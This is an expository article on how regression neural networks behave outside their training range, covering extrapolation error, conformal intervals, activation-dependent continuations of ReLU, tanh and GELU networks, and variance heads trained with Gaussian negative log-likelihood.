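# Regression networks outside their training range: silent extrapolation errors and predicted variance as a warning

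## Regression networks, the training range and what a confident output is

A regression network is a neural network whose output is a real number (or several), where a classifier would output a choice among labels. Engineers use such networks to predict the energy of a molecule from the positions of its atoms, or tomorrow's temperature from today's weather map. Mechanically the network is a function f(x) with a large number of adjustable weights. The engineer collects pairs of inputs and measured targets, (x₁, y₁) up to (xₙ, yₙ), and an optimisation procedure called gradient descent nudges the weights until each f(xᵢ) comes close to its yᵢ. The usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error:

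MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

When the same x has several different y values, their average is the prediction that minimises the squared error at that x. So a network that trains well on plenty of data approximates the average target at each input, which statisticians call the conditional mean.

After training, f is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and a simple nonlinear function, so it can be computed for any numerical input. For example, a network that learned house prices from houses between 40 and 200 square metres will also output a price for 5,000 square metres, or for −3. That price has the same number of decimals as any other, and nothing in the output indicates that it is a guess.

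Each term of the MSE measures the error at one training point. Large errors near many training points therefore raise the loss, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it. An error at 5,000 square metres, outside the training range, doesn't affect the loss. The weights still determine f's predictions there, but only as a by-product of fitting the training data. For example, a network built from the common ReLU activation, max(0, z), continues in nearly a straight line.

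Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, make the same point in statistical terms. The support is the region where inputs occur. Inside it, the distribution that generates the data determines the conditional mean, and a flexible method can recover it under ordinary assumptions such as smoothness. Even infinitely many data points from inside the support would not determine the conditional mean outside it. Extrapolation therefore needs a further assumption, such as that a straight line or other parametric form holds everywhere, that a property like periodicity carries over, or that a physical law governs both regions. Their example is predicting a drug's effect on infants from a trial on adults, when the trial data can't show how far adult physiology is a guide to that of infants.

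### The training range

The training range is the region of inputs that the training data cover, and an out-of-range input is any input outside it. With a single input variable this is easy to picture. The range may be an interval, like the 40 to 200 square metres above. It may also be an interval with a gap: if the training inputs fill the stretch from −4 to −1 and the stretch from 1 to 4, then x = 0 has data on both sides and none within a distance of 1, and it counts as out of range. (Any finite sample leaves small gaps between neighbouring points. Whether a gap is wide enough to matter depends on how quickly the true function can bend inside it, which is a matter of judgement.)

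The training range is much harder to define in many dimensions. The obvious generalisation of an interval is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the training points. In a plane, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as predicting at a new point inside the hull and extrapolation as predicting at one outside it. One defect of this definition appears even in one dimension. The hull of the gapped data above is the whole interval from −4 to 4, so points in the gap count as interpolation.

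The other defect is that in high dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull. Balestriero and co-authors cite a theorem for points spread uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point lands in the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. At d = 100, that threshold is around ten trillion points. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which there are more dimensions than data points. The hull then lies in a flat slice of the space, and a new point practically never lands in it.

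Real data behave much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues ran ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, through a standard pretrained image network and kept a small random subset of the 512 numbers the network uses to represent each picture. The share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images was 90% with 10 of those numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Yet networks classify such test images well. The researchers conclude that lying outside the hull is normal and does not predict failure.

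In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the geometry but disputes the conclusion. If training points lie on a curved line through a large space, a new point between two of them on the line is outside their hull because the line bends. To test whether something similar happens in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot took the last hidden layer of several image classifiers, 128 numbers wide, and compressed it with a second network. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy, and the vast majority of test images lay inside the training hull in that compressed space. Distance to the nearest training examples tracked accuracy better than hull membership did.

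These results are compatible, though they differ over which coordinates to draw the hull in. Both come from classifiers, so neither measures a regression error. They leave "covered by the data" meaning something like "close to training points, in a representation that matters for the task", which is much vaguer than an interval. Pfister and Bühlmann also note that the support is often unknown and hard to estimate when the input has several dimensions. A person can check by eye whether a floor area lies between 40 and 200, but not whether the training data covers a picture with 3,072 pixel values. This is much of the appeal of having the network supply its own warning.

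### Extrapolation error

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, give the definition that fits here. Let g be the true function, f the trained model, D the support of the training inputs, and 𝒫 some probability distribution over inputs outside D. With a loss function ℓ, such as the squared difference, the extrapolation error of f is

E over x ~ 𝒫 of ℓ(f(x), g(x)),

that is, the average loss on out-of-range inputs. Two details are easy to miss. The comparison is with g itself and not with a noisy measurement of it. And the value depends on 𝒫, so a model has no single extrapolation error until someone specifies which outside inputs count and how often each occurs.

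The extrapolation error depends heavily on the choice of test inputs, as a small example shows. Let the true function be g(x) = x², with training inputs between −1 and 1 and measurement noise of standard deviation 0.1. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network fits the parabola perfectly inside the training range and continues along the tangent, 2x − 1, beyond x = 1. The gap between truth and prediction is then (x − 1)². With squared loss, the extrapolation error is 0.2 if the test inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2. If they are spread evenly from 1 to 3, the same network has an error of 3.2, sixteen times as much.

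The parabola also shows how much the extrapolation depends on what is assumed about the function outside the data. Pfister and Bühlmann propose to bound the true function there by assuming that its derivatives of some chosen order are no more extreme outside the data than inside. If the assumption is applied to the slope, the upper bound beyond x = 1 is the tangent at that point, and the true parabola lies above it for every x > 1. If it is applied to the second derivative, which for x² equals 2 everywhere, the upper and lower bounds both coincide with the parabola, and the extrapolation is exact. The data between −1 and 1 are the same in both cases and give no information about which order to choose.

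### What "confident" can mean for a bare number

A classifier can be called confident when it assigns 99% probability to one label, but a regression network that outputs 3.0 hasn't assigned a probability to anything. When people call such an output confident, they are usually adding an error bar from one of a few other sources.

The loss itself implies one. Suppose the target at each x follows a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on f(x), with the same variance σ² at every input. The negative log-likelihood of one data point is then, up to a constant,

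½ log σ² + (y − f(x))² / (2σ²).

With σ held fixed, the f that minimises the average of this expression is the f that minimises the MSE. With f held fixed, setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = MSE. So someone who trains with squared error and reads the result probabilistically has already accepted an error bar of ±√MSE, equally wide at every input. (Letting σ² vary with x turns the same formula into the loss for a variance head.)

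In practice, most users set the error bar by holding out a random share of the examples, training on the rest, and measuring the error on the held-out share. This guards against a network that has memorised its training set. In the parabola example, the held-out root-mean-square error would be about 0.1, and a user would reasonably write "±0.1" beside every prediction, including the one at x = 3, where the network outputs 5 and the true value is 9.

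Split conformal prediction is a more careful version of the same idea, and it comes with a theorem. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) describes the basic method before improving on it. The method fits the model on one part of the data and computes the absolute residuals |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| on the other part, the calibration set. For intervals that should contain the truth 90% of the time, it takes roughly the 90th percentile of those residuals, q, and reports f(x) ± q for every new x.

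A counting argument shows why it works. With 99 calibration points, let q be the 90th smallest residual. If the new point comes from the same distribution as the calibration points, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ordering (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% probability of being among the first 90 and therefore no larger than q. The argument doesn't assume that the residuals follow a bell curve or that the network is accurate, though a bad network will have a large q.

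The precise term for "the same kind of thing" is exchangeability. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for symbolic regression, defines it as a joint distribution that stays the same when the data points are reordered, which is a weaker requirement than independent draws from one distribution. The whole guarantee depends on exchangeability because, as *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) explains, it allows an assessment made on the calibration sample to apply to future observations.

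Even where the condition holds, 90% coverage is guaranteed only on average over inputs. The interval is 2q wide everywhere, so it can be too wide where the noise is low and too narrow where it is high, and still cover 90% overall. In a simulation by Romano and colleagues where the noise varied across inputs, the basic interval was 2.91 wide at every point. Their variant, which starts from estimates of the upper and lower quantiles at each x, reached about the same coverage with an average width of 1.99. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that no method can guarantee 90% coverage at each separate input without assumptions about the distribution.

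### Held-out data come from inside the range

Splitting examples at random between the training set and the held-out set makes both sets cover the same region of inputs, so the held-out residuals measure error only inside that region.

A function that equals x² up to x = 1 could continue as x² beyond that point, stay flat at 1, or follow the tangent. An engineer who samples inputs between −1 and 1 would collect the same data in all three cases, train the same network, and compute the same held-out error and the same conformal q. At x = 2 the network outputs 3, so its error is 1 if the parabola continues, 2 if the function is flat, and zero if it follows the tangent. Any statistic computed from the held-out set is the same in all three cases, so it can't show which of these errors the network makes. A larger held-out set only measures the error inside the training range more precisely.

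The conformal theorem does not apply here, so none of this violates it. An input at x = 2 is not exchangeable with calibration inputs that all lie between −1 and 1, because it could still be identified after shuffling. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) state in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that conformal intervals do not control behaviour outside the support of the calibration data. The variable-width version of Romano and his co-authors has the same guarantee under the same condition, and its widths beyond the data also come from a learned function that is extrapolating.

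Haußmann and colleagues also ran the comparison on a one-dimensional toy problem, with training data from a finite interval and test data from a wider one. They tested a network with conformal intervals, a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network and an ensemble trained with a penalty that pushes its members apart. All four methods had close to their nominal coverage on test points inside the training interval, but deviated clearly from it once the test included points outside. The size of the deviations means little because the test used only one toy function, but the conformal network's good coverage inside the interval was no warning that its coverage would deviate when outside points were included.

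An engineer can do better than a random split by holding out a region, for example by training on −1 to 0.5 and testing on 0.5 to 1. This measures an extrapolation error for one 𝒫 close to the data, and it can expose a network that goes wrong immediately past the edge of its training range. The network's accuracy beyond 1 remains an assumption.

In weather forecasting, good average performance concealed weaker results on record-breaking events, though the interpretation is disputed. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a test on the years 2018 and 2020. Machine-learned models mostly beat the leading European physics-based model over all forecasts, but the physics-based model did better on events that broke the record of the training period. The investigators attributed this to the learned models' limited extrapolation.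 *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) finds the opposite for record heat over land when the learned models output a whole distribution. It points to squared-error loss as the weakness of the earlier learned models, because a model that estimates the conditional mean will underestimate extremes. *Beyond the record* (2026) also argues that the fair test is whether a forecast gives a record meaningful probability, even when the forecast's average stays within the historical range.

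The newer papers weaken the case for a general extrapolation failure, though the heat study does not rule one out. The example is also uncertain evidence for or against one, because a record temperature is outside the range of past targets, but the input, the weather map from a few days earlier, may have been fairly ordinary.

### What a warning signal has to do

Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the scatter in the target at a given input that collecting more data there cannot reduce. If a thermometer's readings fluctuate randomly by a tenth of a degree, that fluctuation sets a minimum on the measured error of every model that predicts them.

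Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which function is correct, and more data in the right place would reduce it. In the parabola example, the noise is 0.1 at every input, and the error of 4 at x = 3 comes entirely from ignorance.

The constant error bars described above measure noise plus any misfit that remains inside the training range. A warning signal, by contrast, is a number that accompanies each prediction and should be larger where the prediction deserves less trust. Two candidates are the variance predicted by a variance head and the disagreement among several separately trained networks. People want three things from such a signal, and each needs its own test.

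One job of a warning signal is flagging, or telling out-of-range inputs from in-range ones. The standard measure is the detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-range input gets a higher signal than a randomly chosen in-range input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Like extrapolation error, the AUROC depends on which out-of-range inputs the tester picks, and distant ones may be much easier to flag than near ones.

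Ranking means ordering inputs by their likely error. It is usually measured with Spearman's rank correlation between the signal and the actual absolute error, which compares each input's position when sorted by one with its position when sorted by the other. A signal can flag out-of-range inputs well without ranking errors well. For example, a signal that is 0 inside the training range and 1 outside it flags out-of-range inputs perfectly but can't show which of two out-of-range predictions is worse. An out-of-range input should also be flagged even if its error is small because the true function happens to follow the network's extrapolation.

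Sizing an error means getting its magnitude right, so the signal has to be a standard deviation σ in the units of the target. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated error bars. For a calibrated Gaussian, it is about 68% at ±1σ and 95% at ±2σ. The error-to-spread ratio is the mean absolute error divided by the mean σ. Its calibrated value is about 0.80, because the average absolute value of a zero-mean Gaussian variable is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation. Higher values mean the errors are larger than the bars imply. The parabola network, with its bar of ±0.1, has a ratio of about 13 on inputs spread evenly from 1 to 3.

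That constant error bar is a useful baseline. Inside the training range, it is the right size on average. But because it is the same for every input, it cannot rank them, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Error bars can therefore have good coverage on held-out data and still give no warning.

Predicted uncertainty can also rank errors well but badly misstate their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examines a learned simulator of a four-legged robot, in which disagreement among an ensemble of five predictors serves as a penalty when a policy trains inside the simulator. Over hundred-step forecasts, the disagreement had a rank correlation of +0.90 with the actual error, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one sigma of the prediction, where 68% would be right. (If the errors were Gaussian and all of one size, coverage that low would mean a σ about seventeen times too small.) The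 rank correlation alone would not have revealed this problem. It arose partly because the released code feeds every member the ensemble's average prediction at each step, so the members' separate errors never accumulate. Letting each member run on its own predictions raised coverage to 33%. Rescaling the spread separately for each forecast length corrected one-sigma coverage but not two-sigma coverage, so the largest errors still did not fit the error bars. The measurements cover one robot with one gait, and the error there grows with the number of forecast steps, which is not the same as distance from the training data.

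## How a trained network continues its function beyond the data

A network small enough to work out by hand already shows how larger ones extrapolate. Each hidden unit of a ReLU network multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and applies relu(z) = max(0, z). Its output is zero on one side of some point and a sloping straight line on the other. The network's output is a weighted sum of these bent lines. Here is one with six hidden units:

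f(x) = relu(x) + 2 relu(x − 1) + 2 relu(x − 2) + relu(−x) + 2 relu(−x − 1) + 2 relu(−x − 2)

For positive x the last three terms are zero. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is active, and the slope is 1. The second unit switches on at x = 1 and raises the slope to 3, and the third raises it to 5 at x = 2. The values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 0, 1, 4 and 9. The left half is a mirror image, so f equals x² at every integer from −3 to 3. Between neighbouring integers n and n + 1, f follows a chord of the parabola, and the gap between them is (x − n)(n + 1 − x), which is at most 0.25.

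This is a decent fit if the training range is −3 to 3. Beyond 3, no more units switch on, so the slope stays at 5.

| x | Network | x² | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| 10 | 44 | 100 | 56 |

At a distance t past the edge of the training range, the true value is (3 + t)² and the network predicts 9 + 5t, so the error is t² + t.

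Placing the network's kinks closer together greatly reduces its error inside the training range but hardly reduces it outside. If the kinks are h apart, the largest error inside is h²/4, the last slope is 6 − h, and the error at a distance t beyond the range is t² + ht. As h shrinks from 1 to zero, the error inside vanishes, but the error at x = 10 only falls from 56 to 49.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with twelve hidden units on the same parabola over the same interval. Going from 5 to 150 training points cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from better placement of the kinks, which training adjusted only to improve the fit between −3 and 3.

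Researchers have known about this failure since at least 1992. Xu and colleagues cite two reports from that year, one by Barnard and Wessels and one by Haley and Soloway, of feedforward networks that extrapolated badly when learning simple polynomials.

### How soon the continuation becomes straight

A ReLU network has finitely many units, so its output along any ray from the origin has finitely many kinks and is a straight line beyond the last one. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) prove this for networks of any depth in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*. The same geometry makes ReLU classifiers arbitrarily confident far from their data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The last kink might be a long way out, and the architecture does not determine which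 line the network will follow beyond it.

Adding a seventh unit, c · relu(x − 3), to the network above illustrates the second point. The function doesn't change between −3 and 3, but its slope beyond 3 becomes 5 + c. The training loss is the same for every c, including c = −5, which makes the function constant beyond 3. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (Hong and Kratsios, 2024) constructs one-dimensional ReLU networks that pass through every data point and stay constant on either side of the data. So if trained networks have a typical continuation, it must depend on the training procedure as well as the architecture.

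Xu and colleagues analyse that training procedure in an idealised setting, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the network is infinitely wide, its random initial weights have a particular scaling, and gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps. Under these conditions, the initial network defines infinitely many features, and the trained network is exactly the combination of them that fits the data with the smallest overall weights.

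Their Theorem 1 concerns a two-layer ReLU network (one hidden layer plus an output) trained with squared loss in this regime. Pick a direction v, go out to the point tv, and measure the average slope over a further stretch of length h:

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h.

As t grows, this slope converges to a constant β_v that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the slope and β_v shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

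The proof works by counting the units that have yet to switch. Along a ray, each unit turns on or off at most once. The units that have yet to switch at distance t are those whose bias opposes and outweighs the input's contribution. If weights and biases come from the same normal distribution, the share of such units is arctan(1/t)/π, which is 25% at t = 1, about 3% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. Each remaining switch could still bend the function, but fewer remain as t grows, so the slope settles.

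The proof covers only two-layer networks of infinite width, which no practical network has, so the experiments matter at least as much as the theorem. Xu and colleagues trained networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer, on inputs with one, two or eight dimensions. For each of over 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings, they picked 5,000 random directions and recorded 100 predictions along each, from the edge of the training range to about ten times that range. Then they fitted a straight line to each set of predictions and computed R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. They report in the main text that R² was always above 0.99, but more exactly in the appendix that over 96% of the values were above 0.99.

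That threshold is less strict than it sounds, because a straight line fitted to a perfect parabola between 1 and 11 has an R² of about 0.96. But 0.99 still rules out a network that continues the parabola. The linear fit also held from the edge of the training range outward, whereas the theorem describes only the limit.

If a network continues in a straight line beyond its training data, it can only be accurate there for functions that are nearly straight along rays from the origin. In experiments consistent with this, networks trained on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets all had large errors outside the training range, across widely varying learning rates, widths and depths.

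### When a straight continuation is correct

Linear targets should be the easiest to extrapolate, but even then success depends on where the training data lie. Suppose the true function is g(x) = x and every training input is positive. The one-unit network relu(x) fits this data perfectly but returns 0 for every negative input. Ordinary linear regression would extrapolate correctly, because two points determine a line. A ReLU network can have a different slope on each side of zero, so it needs data on both sides.

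Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues generalises this to many dimensions. Suppose the target is linear, g(x) = βᵀx, and the training inputs come from a region containing a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube or sphere around the origin. Then a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime converges to the target everywhere as the number of examples grows. A companion lemma shows that 2d examples are enough for an exact match in d dimensions, provided they consist of d mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives.

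The researchers tested the condition by breaking it. With inputs of up to 32 dimensions, networks extrapolated linear targets well when the training data surrounded the origin. When the experimenters held one input fixed at 0.1, or allowed some inputs to take only positive values, the error outside the range was often much larger. Something similar can happen when two inputs always rise and fall together in the training data, since some combinations of them then never occur. (A practical consequence, at least with a single input, is that subtracting the average from the inputs before training helps to meet the condition. Floor areas from 40 to 200 square metres lie on one side of zero, and centred floor areas lie on both.)

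ReLU networks can also extrapolate some functions with kinks. The absolute value |x| equals relu(x) + relu(−x), so a ReLU network can represent it exactly, and Rocha and colleagues report essentially zero extrapolation error when the training interval contains the kink at 0. Xu and colleagues found that networks could also extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of many inputs, but only with suitable training settings. With other settings, a network with the same kind of units failed on the same target, so being able to represent a function does not guarantee that training will find it.

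Rocha and colleagues also require every kink of the target function to lie inside the training range. Their example is a sawtooth with fifty teeth. A large enough ReLU network can represent it exactly, but one trained on three teeth has no data about the other forty-seven and doesn't reproduce them.

Hong and Kratsios bound the error for targets that are not piecewise linear but have a limited slope. If the target never changes by more than L per unit of distance, there is a ReLU network whose error outside a cube of data is at most L times the distance to the cube, plus a small term that shrinks as the network grows. The bound holds for a network they construct, which training may not find. Like Pfister and Bühlmann's bounds, it also assumes that the limit on the slope holds outside the data.

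### Other activation functions

The sigmoid and tanh activation functions, which are older than ReLU, are S-shaped and level off at both ends. Once the input is extreme enough, every unit in the first hidden layer is nearly constant, and so is everything computed from it. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the output of a tanh network of any depth converges to a constant as the input grows in any fixed direction. For a single input variable, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) show in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that the difference from the final constant shrinks exponentially beyond the training interval.

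Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, gives an example in which the choice of activation determines whether a network's prediction is too high or too low. Clay soil under load settles quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Kumar generated 20 measurements from the first two years of such settlement and trained three networks on them, one each with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units, and all three matched the measurements to within 2 or 3 mm. At year 10, the true settlement was 99.3 mm, but the ReLU network predicted about 290 mm and the tanh and sigmoid networks about 60 mm.

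The predicted 290 mm is more than even a straight continuation of the true curve would give. At year 2 the curve is at 63 mm and rising by 18 mm a year, so its tangent reaches about 210 mm at year 10. The network's line was much steeper than this tangent, although the network fit the curve inside the range as well as the others did. A network can have only a small error in its values near the edge of the range but a large error in its slope there, and a ReLU network extrapolates by extending that slope.

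A saturating network can also level off at a value some distance from those at the edge of the training data. In the experiments by Rocha and colleagues, a sigmoid network trained on x² from −3 to 3 kept rising past 9, the value of x² at both ends of that range, and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. This is compatible with exponential convergence to a constant, because the rate and the constant both depend on the trained weights.

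GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so a single unit is nearly linear for large positive z and nearly zero for large negative z. A GELU network can still grow without bound on both sides of the data because, as Rocha and colleagues point out, a trained network has units with positive input weights and units with negative ones. For example, the sum of two GELU units with input weights of +1 and −1 grows like |x| on both sides.

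In their trained network, 34 of 64 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The function ended with slopes of +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000. Fourteen of the fifteen networks they checked diverged on both sides. The exception had ended training with every input weight positive, and it fitted badly. (Over the window from −6 to 6, GELU actually followed the parabola more closely than ReLU or sigmoid did. The trouble is further out.)

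This result is not very surprising, since a single ReLU unit is also flat on one side and ReLU networks need not be. Ziyin and colleagues noted in 2020 that their proof uses only the activation function's behaviour at extreme inputs, so it also applies to Swish, which is similar to GELU, and to most other ReLU variants. The newer measurements also show that the slopes are far from zero on both sides. Rocha and colleagues limit the claim of divergence to networks with an unbounded output and no normalisation layers, since the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs often approach a constant instead.

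Xu and colleagues tested several activations on several target functions and found that a network extrapolates well when its activation resembles the target. Tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target when the training range was wide enough. A two-layer network with the activation z² computes a polynomial of degree two, and it extrapolated quadratic targets well. A four-layer network with the same activation did not extrapolate them well, because squaring three times produces polynomials of degree eight, and the terms above degree two dominate outside the training range.

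Networks with sine or cosine activations are hard to train, although these functions seem a natural choice for periodic targets. Ziyin and colleagues explain that shifting a unit's input by 2π leaves a sine unchanged, so the loss has infinitely many local minima. Their alternative, called Snake, is x + sin²(x). It never decreases, which makes it easier to train, and it still has a periodic term. When trained on data from a sine curve, a Snake network continued the oscillation beyond the data at the right frequency and with a slightly wrong amplitude, while ReLU and tanh networks did not oscillate there.

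### Why the data cannot choose the continuation

No activation gets around the problem of the function that could continue past x = 1 as a parabola, a tangent or a flat line: data from inside the range fit all three. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, use a pair of such functions to work out how much the data can reveal. One is sin(x). The other is its ninth-order Taylor polynomial,

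T(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880.

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial differ by at most 0.007 and look like one curve on a plot. At 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9, and at 3π the polynomial is close to 800.

Could a very careful analyst tell them apart from data inside the window? Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any procedure, including cross-validation and held-out loss. Suppose n measurements come from one of two functions whose root-mean-square difference on the window is ε, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Then, for at least one of the two functions, the probability of identifying it correctly is no more than

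Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.00145. With 1,000 measurements and noise of 0.1, the limit is 59%, and a coin toss gives 50%.

A hundred thousand measurements inside the training range would distinguish the sine from the polynomial, though that many would not distinguish every pair of functions. Measurements slightly outside the range are far more informative. At x = 4, where the two functions differ by 0.095, ten measurements identify the right one 93% of the time, according to a second result in the same work.

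The researchers also trained a tanh network with five hidden layers of 256 units on noise-free data from each function. They measured the error between π and 3π as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so a network that always outputs zero scores 100%. When trained on the sine, the network had an error of 0.3% inside the window and 155.9% outside it. When trained on the polynomial, its error outside the window was 154.3% against the sine and 100.5% against the polynomial. Its continuation matched neither function and was apparently much the same whichever one had produced the data.

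### Putting the missing assumption into the network

Changing the coordinates of the input is one way to supply an assumption about how the function continues. Aguilar and colleagues replaced x with the pair (sin x, cos x), a point on the unit circle. The training window from −π to π covers the entire circle, so every input is within range in the new coordinates. For example, 2π lands on the same point as 0. An MLP (a plain feedforward network) trained this way had an error of 0.3% between π and 3π, the same as inside the window.

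The researchers gave the network the answer, sin x, as an input. They acknowledge this and report that ordinary linear regression on the same two features has an error of 0.0%. The experiment shows that the network's success came from the assumption of periodicity. Scored against the polynomial, the same network had an error of 99.8%, and its output would have been just as smooth if the polynomial had been the true function.

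A second experiment used x² and the exponential 4^(x−1), which are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by only about 0.25 in between. The training data covered that interval, with noise of 0.2, and the test ran from 2 to 10. Taking logarithms of both the input and the target turns x² into a straight line. Linear regression in those coordinates had an error of 3.2% when trained on x². When trained on the exponential instead, it still produced a curve very close to x², with an error of 5.6% against x² and 99.8% against the exponential. The choice of coordinates had far more effect than the data on how the fit continued beyond the training range.

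Correct coordinates were not sufficient either, since a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%. The circle maps the whole number line back onto the training data, but a logarithm only compresses it. The training inputs lie between 0 and 0.69 and the test inputs between 0.69 and 2.30, so the network still has to extrapolate, and unlike linear regression, it need not follow a straight line.

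Engineers can also build the nonlinear part of a calculation into the network, so that it has only a linear part to learn. Xu and colleagues did this for the motion of stars under gravity. The plain network received each star's mass, position and velocity, and extrapolated poorly to larger masses or shorter distances. The researchers then supplied, for each pair of stars, the mass times the separation vector divided by the cube of the distance. The network could already compute this quantity from its inputs, but supplying it removed the nonlinear part of the problem, and the errors outside the training range fell considerably.

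The same idea explains why some networks extrapolate well on graphs. A standard algorithm for finding the shortest routes on a road map repeatedly adds the length of a road to a known distance and keeps the minimum. If the network's architecture already takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. Networks built this way extrapolated to larger graphs and longer roads than those in training, but networks that summed over neighbours instead of taking the minimum did not.

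All of this requires knowing the right structure. Dakhmouche and Gorji ask whether a more general change would help, and they begin by comparing networks with physical laws. The Navier–Stokes equation describes both smooth and turbulent flow, but a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulence badly. They attribute the difference to "structural variability", meaning that the terms of a physical law can differ in kind, while a network repeatedly composes one kind of function. To increase the variety, they trained a weighted sum of sigmoid subnetworks of different depths.

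On a sine target this lowered the mean squared error outside the range from 1.172 to 0.082, and on a quadratic from 0.218 to 0.149. On a tanh target, which suits an ordinary sigmoid network, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On electricity data the improvement was clear for the shortest extrapolation window (15.0 to 11.5) but very small for the longest (12.2 to 12.0). The theory is also narrower than the claim, because the proof covers only building blocks that all satisfy one fixed linear differential equation, and sigmoid units with adjustable weights don't. With only four toy functions and one real dataset, it is hard to tell how far the large improvement on the sine target generalises.

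Adding the physical law to the training loss is a more direct approach, and Kumar tested it on a damped oscillation. The network had ten measurements from the first 0.36 seconds, and the loss also penalised violations of the equation of motion at 30 points between 0 and 1 second. Up to 1 second the network reproduced the exact solution, even where it had no measurements. After that it drifted, and by 2 seconds its output no longer oscillated. The equation still holds at 2 seconds, but the penalty applied only at the 30 points, and beyond them the network extrapolated like an ordinary tanh network.

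## The variance head: what it is trained to report and how training goes wrong

A variance head is a second network output, σ²(x), that estimates the variance of the target at input x. The first output, μ(x), is the network's prediction, which estimates the target's mean. With a variance head, the error bar can vary with the input instead of staying fixed at ±√MSE. *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (Nix and Weigend, 1994) proposed the design that most later work starts from.

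The difficulty is that the second output has no target to train on. The data contain a measured y for each x, but no measured variance. Nix and Weigend train both outputs together on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL). For one data point, and leaving out a constant, it is

ℓ = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)).

This is the formula that implied a constant error bar when σ² was fixed, but now σ² is a function of x with weights of its own. The second term makes a small variance expensive where the errors are large. The first makes a large variance expensive everywhere. Gradient descent follows the two derivatives:

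∂ℓ/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂ℓ/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted variance is positive when the variance is larger than the squared error and negative when it is smaller. Each training step therefore moves the variance towards the squared error, which in effect serves as the variance target missing from the data.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted mean is the one that squared error would give, divided by σ². Data points with low predicted variance therefore influence the mean more than those with high predicted variance. Nix and Weigend call this weighted regression. It helps when the predicted variance reflects real noise, because the network then fits the precise measurements closely without following the noisy ones. It harms the fit when the predicted variance is wrong.

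### Why the network outputs a logarithm

A variance has to be positive, but the raw output of a network can be any number. Nix and Weigend pass the raw output s through an exponential, σ² = eˢ, so s is the log variance. (Some later networks use the softplus function log(1 + eˢ), which is also always positive.) The derivative with respect to s is

∂ℓ/∂s = ½ (1 − (y − μ)² / σ²).

The derivative of the loss with respect to the log variance, s = log σ², depends only on the ratio of the squared error to the variance, so measuring the target in centimetres instead of metres doesn't change it. It also stays large enough for gradient descent to work when the predicted variance is far too large. With a squared error of 1 and a variance of 100, it is about 0.5, while the derivative with respect to σ² is about 0.005, so small that gradient descent would hardly change the variance.

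Nix and Weigend gave the variance output its own hidden layer, which receives both the raw inputs and the output of the hidden layer used for the mean. They found worse results when the variance was computed directly from features tailored to the mean. Many current networks use this second design, adding one output node for the variance to a shared stack of layers, often called the trunk. Whether the variance has its own hidden layer matters for several of the repairs below.

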